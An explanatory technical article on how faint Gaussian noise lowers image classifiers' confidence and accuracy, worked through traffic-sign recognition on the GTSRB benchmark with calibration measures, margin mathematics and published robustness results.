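# How Gaussian noise lowers an image classifier's confidence: traffic signs and safety-critical perception

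## What is a classifier's confidence, and what does Gaussian noise do to an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. In a car, other software first finds a traffic sign in the camera frame and crops it out, and the classifier then assigns it a class, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 50". The classifier also gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the car's other software can use to decide how far to rely on the predicted class. Random noise in the picture can greatly lower the confidence, even when the noise is so faint that a person can still read the sign easily. Noise can also change the predicted class, which is a different failure. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) separate the two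 by describing a network's output as a predicted class and a confidence, which should equal the probability that the prediction is correct.

### From pixels to a probability

A colour picture of a stop sign, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, making a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, called grey levels, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers, most of which compute weighted sums of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative.

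Suppose the classifier knows 43 classes. For illustration, let the stop logit be 9.0, let the logit for "no entry" (another red sign with white markings) be 4.4, and let the other 41 lie near −4. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence. In the example, the stop class gets 99% and the no-entry class gets about 1%.

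Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the formula reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m)}$$

where m is the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. The stop sign has m = 9.0 − 4.4 = 4.6. Since exp(−4.6) is about 0.01, the confidence is 1/1.01, or 99%. Now let noise pull the stop logit down to 6.8 and push no entry up to 6.2. The margin is 0.6, exp(−0.6) is about 0.55, and the confidence is 1/1.55, about 65%. The label is still stop.

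This curve is very flat at the top. Reducing the margin from 12 to 8 barely changes the confidence, which falls from 99.9994% to 99.97%, but the same 4-unit loss starting from 4.6 lowers it by 34 percentage points. Two stop signs whose confidences both round to 99% or more can therefore have very different margins.

The two-class formula also gives an upper limit on the confidence when there are more classes. With 43 classes and a margin of 4.6, the confidence is 99% if only one rival has a non-negligible probability, but 70% if all 42 rivals tie for second place. Noise can therefore lower the confidence without changing the margin, by raising the scores of many unlikely classes.

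### Gaussian noise of level σ

To add Gaussian noise, a tester draws an independent random number for each of the 3,072 values, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it. Some sums land below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image file cannot hold, so the code cuts them back to the nearest limit. This step is clipping:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

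A σ of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels out of 255. Roughly two thirds of the pixel values change by 5 levels or less, 95% by 10 or less, and about one in 370 by more than 15. On a well-lit sign, this looks like slight grain.

Noise at σ = 0.02 is also mild by the standards of robustness research. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs at five strengths each. The software library YAMLE implements these corruptions, with σ ranging from 0.04 to 0.10 for images of up to 32 pixels and from 0.08 to 0.38 for images of 65 pixels or more. So 0.02 is half the lowest setting for small images and a quarter of the lowest for large ones.

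Faint noise on each value adds up over the whole picture. The 3,072 random numbers form a vector. Each squared component averages σ², so the squared length averages nσ² for n components, and the typical length is σ√n. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a length of 5.54 for n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.02 the length is about 1.1 and hardly varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so nearly all the noisy copies of a picture lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean picture. That geometry is part of why faint noise can move the margin.

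A value of σ means little without the image size. At 299 × 299 pixels, n is 268,203, and σ = 0.02 gives a noise vector of length 10.4. It also matters whether the noise is added before or after resizing. If a tester adds noise with σ = 0.02 to a 128 × 128 image and then shrinks it to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the noise that reaches the network has a σ of only 0.005.

Because of clipping, heavy Gaussian noise also lowers an image's contrast. A pure white value cannot get any brighter, so clipping cancels the half of the noise draws that would brighten it, while the other half still darken it. Averaged over all draws, white darkens by 0.4σ, which is 2 grey levels at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.38, the top ImageNet-C setting, white loses about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale and black gains as much.

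### What the noise imitates in a camera

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe Gaussian noise as a corruption that can appear in low light. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) apply it to traffic signs as one model of imperfect image capture or processing.

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, sets out the physics in its Standard 1288, which defines how to measure the noise of industrial cameras. Light arrives as photons, and photons free electrons in each pixel. The number of electrons fluctuates according to a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean: a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average fluctuates by about 100, and a pixel that collects 100 fluctuates by about 10. The read-out and amplifier circuits add normally distributed noise that does not depend on the light. Rounding to whole grey levels adds a small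 uniform error. The variances add up:

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_q^2 + K(\mu_y - \mu_{y.\mathrm{dark}})$$

K is the gain in grey levels per electron, σ_d is the read-out noise in electrons, σ_q is the rounding error, and the last bracket is the brightness above the dark level. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ imitates the first term but leaves out the last term, photon noise, which grows in proportion to brightness. If the read-out noise is 5 electrons, for example, photon noise is larger in every pixel that collects more than 25 electrons. Fixed-σ noise is therefore a closer match for real noise in deep shadow and near-darkness than on a sunlit sign, where the match is worst.

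That holds for raw sensor values, but in finished images from real cameras, dark pixels are noisier than bright ones, as Kamann and Rother (2019) point out in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. The pattern changes because a camera applies a tone curve that stretches the dark end of the scale. For photon noise alone, a typical curve (brightness to the power 1/2.2) almost exactly cancels the growth with brightness. The curve also stretches read-out noise, making it large in the shadows.

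Kamann and Rother tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, scoring them by the overlap between predicted and true regions. One of their stronger networks scored 78.6% on clean images, 50.2% under noise that varies realistically with brightness, and 14.9% under evenly applied Gaussian noise. A score under one type of noise is therefore a poor guide to the score under another, though the gap doesn't measure the effect of realism alone because the two noises may not be equally strong.

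The other large difference is that the noise in most colour photographs is not independent from pixel to pixel. Most colour sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and demosaicing software fills in the two missing values from the neighbours. Raw noise at one pixel is unrelated to noise at the next, but demosaicing links them, as *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) explains, and JPEG compression then alters the noise again. According to *NM-FlowGAN* (2023), the resulting correlation between neighbouring pixels is strong and similar across camera types and sensitivity settings. Noise is also correlated between colours, and *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 between the colour channels of JPEG photographs. Independent Gaussian noise has zero correlation by definition,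 and *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) measured almost zero between adjacent pixels in such noise. EMVA excludes from its linear noise model any camera that demosaics, denoises or sharpens before the measurement, because each of these steps breaks the independence the model needs.

The difference matters because networks sum over small patches. Averaging nine independent errors in a 3 × 3 patch gives a standard deviation of σ/3, while averaging nine identical errors leaves it at σ. Camera noise falls between these cases because its errors are partly correlated, so at equal σ it affects coarse features, such as the strokes of a letter, more than independent noise does. Filters that respond to differences between adjacent pixels pick up more of the independent noise. Testing is needed to determine which noise does more damage to a given network.

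At night, even the assumption that the error averages to zero fails. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models photon noise, read-out noise (for which a Gaussian is an approximation), a random offset for each row of pixels, and rounding. For low light and high amplification, it adds an error in the black level, the sensor value that counts as zero light. This error is the same across the whole image, and processing can then amplify it 100 to 200 times, which gives dark areas a false tint that averaging over pixels can't remove.

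Gaussian noise roughly approximates one component of a dark image. Researchers keep using it because one number sets its strength and the normal distribution is simple enough to use in proofs.

### The German traffic-sign benchmark

Much of the evidence on traffic signs comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. For this set, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) recorded about 10 hours of video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, all in daytime. They recorded in raw sensor format and demosaicked the sign images afterwards, so every image already contains some real camera noise, with correlated errors in neighbouring pixels. Testers add Gaussian noise on top of this.

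Each physical sign contributes 30 images, taken as the car approaches. All 30 go into the same part of the data, so no test sign appears in training. The 12,630 test images show only about 421 different signs, so error counts are less precise than the number of images suggests. A single right-of-way sign, overexposed in half of its images, caused more than 15% of the errors made by the best network in the 2011 competition. The signs range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, and testers rescale them because most networks need a fixed input size. Berghoff and colleagues trained one network on 32 × 32 inputs and another on 299 × 299. By the arithmetic above, the noise vectors added to these inputs have very different lengths at the same σ.

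Classifiers have almost no accuracy left to gain on clean GTSRB images. Stallkamp and colleagues measured 98.84% accuracy for people on average, 99.22% for the best person and 99.46% for the best entry, a committee of neural networks. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic data set of 211 German sign classes that include the 43 in GTSRB, treats GTSRB as saturated. Its 211 classes also show how few signs GTSRB covers. A softmax over 43 classes has no output for "none of these", so a sign outside those classes still receives one of the 43 labels and a confidence.

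### When is a confidence of 80% right?

No single picture can show whether a confidence was right, since the label on it is simply correct or incorrect. The test needs many pictures. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

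where Y is the true class, Ŷ the label and P̂ the confidence. Overconfidence is confidence above the accuracy achieved, and underconfidence is confidence below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. The tester sorts n predictions into M groups by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions:

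$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An invented example with 1,000 predictions, leaving out the empty groups:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 1.0 |
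| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 86.5% | 84.5% | | ECE = 4.0 points |

The classifier is underconfident in the lowest group and overconfident in the two highest. The overall averages differ by only 2 points because errors in opposite directions cancel. They don't cancel in ECE, which uses absolute gaps, but for the same reason an ECE of 4 points doesn't show the direction of the error. The table shows it, as does a plot of the table, called a reliability diagram. *VOLTA* (2026) credits the 2017 work with making ECE and reliability diagrams popular for neural networks.

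A classifier that is right on 97% of images and assigns 97% confidence to every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot help a safety system pick out the doubtful signs. A low ECE on clean images also does not guarantee a low ECE on noisy ones, because noise can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts.

### Four outcomes

Adding noise to the earlier image of a stop sign, which the classifier reads correctly with 99% confidence, may change the label, lower the confidence, do both, or do neither. The threshold for high confidence depends on the system. In this example, the vehicle's software ignores any reading below 90%.

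| Label | Confidence | Example after noise | Result of the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Stays high | Stop, 98% | A correct reading goes through |
| Holds | Falls | Stop, 65% | The vehicle loses a correct reading |
| Changes | Falls | No entry, 55% | The rule stops a wrong reading |
| Changes | Stays high | No entry, 97% | A wrong reading goes through |

In the four rows, the stop logit minus the no-entry logit is 3.9, 0.6, −0.2 and −3.5. As this difference shrinks to zero, the confidence falls to 50%. As it becomes more negative, the confidence rises again, but for the wrong sign. High confidence after noise therefore doesn't prove that the noise did no harm.

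Two common robustness measures track whether the label changes but ignore confidence. Berghoff and colleagues count an image as robust if the label stays correct under every version of a change that they test. Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often small perturbations flip the label, and they deliberately left out predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration. A classifier could get a perfect score on either measure while its confidence fell from 99% to 65% on every sign. Mean confidence alone doesn't show whether the labels are correct, so a wrong reading at 97% counts almost the same as a correct one at 98%.

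## Why can faint noise lower confidence so much?

Noise with σ = 0.02 changes each pixel value only slightly, but it can lower the stop sign's logit margin from 4.6 to 0.6, as in the earlier example. This is because the margin depends on all 3,072 values, and the tiny effects add up.

### The linear account

Let x be the clean image, δ the noise and m the logit margin. For small changes, the margin is close to a linear function of the pixel values:

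$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + g\cdot\delta = m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The vector g is the gradient of the margin. Its component g_i is a slope: how much the margin rises per unit increase in pixel value i. Each product g_iδ_i is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ|g_i|. The products are independent, so their variances add, and the total change is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation

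$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2} = \sigma\lVert g\rVert$$

Suppose the gradient has a length ‖g‖ of 100. If it is spread evenly over 3,072 values, the slope for each is about 1.8, so changing one value by one grey level moves the margin by only 0.007. Yet noise with σ = 0.02 on every value changes the margin with a standard deviation of s = 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the margin starts at 4.6, a fall of one standard deviation leaves 2.6, or 93% confidence, and a fall of two leaves 0.6, or 65%. The label changes if the margin falls by more than 4.6, or 2.3 standard deviations, which happens in about 1% of draws.

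Rises in the margin don't make up for the falls, because the confidence curve is flat at the top. A rise of one standard deviation lifts the confidence only from 99% to 99.9%. The average confidence over many draws drops to about 96%, although the median stays at 99%. The rule that ignores readings below 90% would discard about 11% of the noisy copies.

Real networks can have gradient lengths of around 100. Ford and colleagues' network correctly classified one picture from CIFAR-10, a public set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in 10 classes, with 99.9995% confidence. They found an image only 0.12 away that the network misclassified. The original picture's confidence corresponds to a margin of about 12, so the margin fell by roughly 100 per unit of distance along the line between the two images. Gradient length differs between images, so a single photograph can't establish a typical value for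 traffic signs.

You can't tell the gradient's length from the confidence on the clean image. For example, a classifier might be 99% confident on two images of stop signs, with a gradient length of 30 for one and 200 for the other. Noise with σ = 0.02 would practically never change the first image's label, but it would change the second's in about 12% of draws.

### Why most draws can fall together

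In the linear account, half of the noise draws raise the margin and half lower it, so the median margin stays at 4.6. If confidence falls on most noisy copies of an image, the margin must also drift down systematically, which could have several causes.

One is curvature. The next term in the approximation involves H, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta, \qquad \text{average drift} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x_i^2}$$

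The sum of the margin's second derivatives is its Laplacian. Where the margin curves downwards, brightening or darkening a pixel lowers the margin, so the effects accumulate instead of cancelling. A drift of −2 at σ = 0.02 requires a Laplacian of −10,000, or about −3.3 per pixel value. With this curvature, a change of 5 grey levels in one value lowers the margin by less than 0.001, but 3,072 such losses add up to 2. If the curvature is spread evenly across the values, the drift is almost the same in every noise draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

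With a drift of −2, the median margin in the example is 2.6 and the median confidence is 93%. The label changes in about 10% of noisy copies, up from 1%. The 90% rule would discard about 41% of all copies, and another 0.8% would pass with the wrong label.

The spread grows in proportion to σ, but this kind of drift grows with σ², so a small increase in noise can matter a great deal:

| σ | Spread s | Drift | Median margin | Median probability of "stop" | Label changes |
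|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.5 | 4.1 | 98% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 2 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 93% | 10% |
| 0.03 | 3 | −4.5 | 0.1 | 52% | 49% |

Without drift, the label would change in only 6% of draws at σ = 0.03. Confidence and the probability of the right class need separate names because they can differ widely. In the last row, the median probability of "stop" is 52%, but the median confidence is about 88%, because the margin falls well below zero in many draws and the classifier confidently predicts "no entry". The table extends a local approximation to larger noise, and a real margin won't keep the same curvature as the noise grows.

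The formula allows the drift to be positive or negative. A plausible reason for a downward drift is that training raised the margin on clean images but not on noisy versions of them. Noise also tends to lower the margin when many other classes have similar logits, because the margin is measured against the highest of them and noise usually raises at least one. This happens even if every logit is exactly linear.

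#### Rectified units

Many networks are built from rectified units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network has curvature only at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. Noise pushes units back and forth across these kinks, which changes the average output.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give the exact average. If a unit's input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, its mean output is

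$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right) + \tau\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Without noise, a unit with an input of exactly zero outputs zero. With noise, its mean output is 0.4τ, because the negative half of the draws becomes zero and the positive half remains. Say τ is 0.5, so the mean output is 0.2. If a thousand such units feed the margin with an average weight of −0.01, they lower it by 2. For a unit at its kink, the mean output grows in proportion to τ, so the drift of a rectified network need not follow σ² exactly.

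Wright and colleagues applied the formula layer by layer to a small network trained on handwritten digits. They compared the predicted mean of each of its 10 logits with the mean over 75,000 noisy copies, and repeated this 200 times. On average, the two means agreed to within about 0.1%. That supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how far the noise moved the mean logits from their clean values.

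The increases can build up with depth. *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that rectified units raise the mean of normally distributed inputs and reduce their variance, and that both effects accumulate across layers. The next layer's weights could cancel the raised mean only if they averaged exactly zero, and *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) points out that a specific set of random weights almost never does. When that study fed random inputs to deep networks, a channel's mean grew with depth until its square exceeded the channel's variance. Without the rectified units, the means stayed near zero. Those experiments show how a shift spreads, but whether it raises or lowers a trained classifier's margin depends on the learned weights.

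#### Batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers also contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, each layer records the mean and standard deviation of each channel of activations (the numbers passed between layers). When the classifier is used, the layer subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored standard deviation. If noise shifts a channel's mean by half a stored standard deviation, the layer passes on values that are all off by 0.5 in the same direction.

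In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the stored batch normalization statistics of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on corrupted images from ImageNet-C without changing any weights. Accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The concurrent study *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also improved robustness by updating these statistics.

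Correcting the shifted means and variances recovered a little under a third of ResNet-50's lost accuracy, or 11.5 of the 37 points it had dropped from about 76% on clean images. The correction did not help a larger network pre-trained on 3.5 billion images. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the shifts explain most of the loss, but these results suggest a smaller share, at least for what this correction can repair.

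Batch normalisation itself is not the root cause. Two types of ResNet-50 without it did slightly better than the batch-normalised version with uncorrected statistics, and clearly worse than the one with corrected statistics. Schneider and colleagues infer that activations shift in those networks too, but they have no stored statistics to correct. All these scores are based on whether the predicted labels are right, so they show that the internal shift is real but don't measure how much it lowers confidence.

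### The half-space picture

The linear account has a geometric form, which Ford and colleagues used to connect two kinds of failure: errors in random noise, and misread images very close to a clean one. If the margin is linear, the images where it equals zero form a flat boundary. Everything beyond the boundary, a half-space, gets the wrong label. The clean image lies at a distance d = m/‖g‖ from the boundary, which is 0.046 in the running example. Noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

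$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford and colleagues note that Alhussein Fawzi and co-workers had already made this observation for linear models. Ford's group asked whether neural networks behave the same way.

In their example, a linear classifier misreads 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The formula puts the nearest misread image at a distance of 0.23, while the typical noise length for 3,072 values is 5.54, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, the typical length would be only 0.17, too short to reach the boundary. The much longer noise still rarely causes an error because it is spread over 3,072 directions. Typically, only about 1/55 of its length points along any one direction, including the one that lowers the margin fastest.

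To test the relation, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a network misread 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then searched for the misread image nearest to the original. Most of the points on their plot, each representing 50 images, lay close to the line for a linear model, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Individual images fit the formula less closely. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found a much closer error, at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri (a lemur). If the boundary with the indri class were flat, 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Either the network misclassified noisy copies of this picture far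 more often than the poodle rate suggests, or the boundary curves away from the picture.

For a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.04, the paper gives a predicted distance to the nearest error of 0.081 and a measured distance of 0.159. It also gives an error rate of 0.21%, but the formula gives a distance of 0.114 for that rate. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. The nearest error found was farther away than either prediction.

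A downward drift would produce that pattern. In the running example with drift, 10% of draws are wrong, so the formula gives a distance of 0.026 to the boundary, although the true distance is still 0.046. But a search can also miss the nearest error, which has the same effect on the comparison. Most points lay near the line, which suggests that drift was usually modest compared with the spread, at least for those networks and at noise strong enough to cause 1% errors. The largest departures came from a network trained to resist worst-case changes, and they were also towards greater distances.

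#### A bound for any shape of boundary

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the network. If a classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest misread image is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A half-space has the fewest other copies near it among all error regions that contain the same share of the copies, so any other shape brings the typical noisy copy closer to an error. The five networks they measured were close to this limit.

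The theorem concerns labels, but it also limits confidence if the margin's slope is limited. In the example with 10% errors at σ = 0.02, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.026 of a misread image. If the slope never exceeds 100, "stop" has a margin of at most 2.6 and a probability of at most 93% on those copies, so the classifier can't assign 99% to "stop" on most noisy copies.

#### Many classes, and where the picture fails

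A classifier with 43 classes has 42 boundaries around each image, and a noisy copy can lie beyond several of them at once. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count such copies more than once. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid this by using a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. They checked the result against direct counts from 10,000 noisy copies per image on four sets of small images. It was accurate at low σ and less accurate as σ grew. Replacing the clean margin with its average over noisy copies reduced the error, as expected from the curvature argument, because that average includes any drift.

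Han and colleagues found that softmax confidence was a poor estimate of how often the predicted label stays the same when noise is added. Softmax confidence depends on the margins, but not on the gradients or the noise level σ. The images whose labels changed most often tended to show an object similar in colour to its background.

Other work limits when the boundary can be treated as flat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, describes boundaries that are flat in some cross-sections near an image and highly curved in others. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case where flatness is a good description. It shows mathematically that very wide networks trained on images that are almost entirely noise approach a linear rule, which picks the class whose average training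 image is most similar to the input. Ordinary-sized networks behaved much the same way on three sets of small greyscale images. A sign classifier trained on clean or lightly noisy images is far from this heavy-noise regime.

### Fine detail that people ignore

In the linear account, the effect of faint noise depends chiefly on the gradient's length, but the account doesn't explain why the gradient should be long. This may be partly because networks rely on fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to alternation from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. The noise is therefore strongest,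 relative to the image, in the fine detail.

The gradient splits into the same wave patterns, and the squared lengths of the parts add up to its squared length. Suppose the coarse patterns contribute a length of 60 and the fine ones 80, for a total of √(60² + 80²) = 100. If the network did not respond to the fine patterns but kept its margin of 4.6, the spread at σ = 0.02 would fall from 2 to 1.2. The label would then change in about 0.006% of draws instead of 1%.

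Yin and colleagues found direct evidence that networks can use fine detail. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with all but the high frequencies removed. Accuracy reached 50%, although people could barely see the remaining detail until the researchers amplified it. They also added one wave pattern at a time to ordinary images, keeping its overall strength the same, and mapped the error rate for each frequency. Ordinarily trained networks were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, including many in the middle of the range.

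In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues had 14 people and 76 networks sort low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, with noise added in one frequency band at a time. Noise disrupted people's recognition only in a band about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide. For the networks, the band was 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise both finer and coarser than the human band impaired the networks but not people.

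This helps explain how a sign can stay easy to read while a network's confidence falls, but it doesn't transfer directly to small sign images. The human band was centred at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and a 32-pixel image can't hold a pattern finer than 16 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but say further experiments are needed to show cause and effect. In their data, however, training against worst-case changes made networks more robust to those changes and widened the band.

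Frequency alone also fails to predict some results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as artificial fog. In the densest fog, that network was 46% accurate, while a network without that training was 74% accurate. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to low-frequency changes such as fog, haze and contrast as harder to obtain. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) proposes a more rigorous measure of frequency sensitivity than error rates under added wave patterns.

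The frequency account also suggests how camera noise can affect a classifier differently from test noise. Han and colleagues extend their formula to correlated noise, for which the variance of the margin becomes gᵀCg, where C is the noise's covariance matrix. Correlation between neighbouring pixels moves variance from fine patterns to coarse ones. As an extreme case, suppose that half of the patterns are coarse and contain all the variance of the correlated noise, with the same σ per pixel. The margin's spread then falls from 2 to 1.7 for the network with gradient parts of 60 and 80, but rises from 1.2 to 1.7 for the network that ignores fine detail. The second network's label changes in 0.3% of draws instead of 0.006%, so a test with independent noise would understate its rate of label changes by a factor of about fifty.

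## How much do traffic-sign classifiers lose in tests?

In published tests, moderate Gaussian noise makes sign classifiers mislabel a few percent more images. Few studies have measured how far confidence falls, and the best figures come from ordinary photographs or from signs in snow and rain.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Berghoff and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and elsewhere, trained two networks on GTSRB. The larger one, an Inception-v3 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, takes 299 × 299 inputs and classified 99.0% of the clean test images correctly. The smaller one, a cut-down version trained from scratch on 32 × 32 inputs, reached 97.4%. During training, the team randomly cropped the images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, shifted their colours and turned some grey, but added no noise.

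Their robustness score is strict because an image fails if the network mislabels it under even one tested version of a change. The score covers only images that the network originally classified correctly. For random noise, such a score depends on the number of draws as well as on σ. If 1% of noise draws change an image's label, 100 draws will produce at least one failure about 63% of the time.

Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, so at most 6.1% of the correctly classified images failed, or roughly 750 per network. The 93.9% is a lower bound that also covers rotation and colour changes such as brightness and hue. The article doesn't give the values of σ, which are in a separate technical report.

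The same networks did far worse when the testers searched for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random. When every pixel could change by up to a small fixed amount, the smaller network was robust on about half of the images and the larger one on almost none. When only a few pixels could change, but by any amount, the smaller network failed on more than a third of the images.

The half-space model explains the gap between random noise and worst-case changes. In a 32 × 32 image, only about 1/55 of the length of random noise lies in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, whereas a worst-case change is aimed in that direction. For 299 × 299 images the share is about 1/518, which may be why the more accurate network was also the more fragile one.

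*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) compared worst-case noise with Gaussian noise on a small network that classified 90.3% of clean GTSRB images correctly. The researchers built worst-case noise for each image, then drew Gaussian noise with the same overall mean and variance. The worst-case noise often changed the label, but the Gaussian noise rarely did. The paper states this as a general observation and gives no rate. The comparison covers only the 52% of images for which the researchers could build effective worst-case noise, so Gaussian noise rarely changed the label even on images known to be vulnerable to worst-case noise.

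Berghoff and colleagues' networks also handled some changes that occur on real roads much worse than random noise. They had very low robustness to a single sticker on the sign. Uneven brightness changes across the sign, such as patches of shade, caused many more failures than uniform ones. The smaller network failed on some signs in direct sunlight and some very dark images.

Combinations lowered the scores further. One score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for doing both. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combined score would be about 88%. Part of the loss is due to the strict scoring, because a combination has many more versions that can fail. Still, the 93.9% floor applies to one change at a time, whereas a camera at dusk produces noise, blur and low brightness together.

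Berghoff and colleagues trained these networks with limited resources and expected carmakers' own networks to be more robust. Their 2021 figures show what ordinary training achieved at the time, not how a current car would perform.

### Which signs get mixed up

*Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) reports a traffic-sign classifier's errors with and without noise. The network takes 48 × 48 images and was trained on 8,880 GTSRB images, under a quarter of the full set. It mislabelled 388 of 10,000 clean test images. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to every image, with a σ drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.1, the errors rose to 788 and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.1%.

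They also asked whether the network's own logits could predict which classes it would confuse. For each class, they collected the 43 logits that the network gave to every training image of that class, and summarised them as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They measured how far apart two classes a and b lie by the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d_{ab} = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}}, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b)$$

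The first term grows as the two means move apart relative to the spread of the logits, and the second grows as the two spreads differ more in size or shape. With a single logit and a standard deviation of 1 for both classes, the distance is 2 when the means are 4 units apart and 8 when they are 8 units apart.

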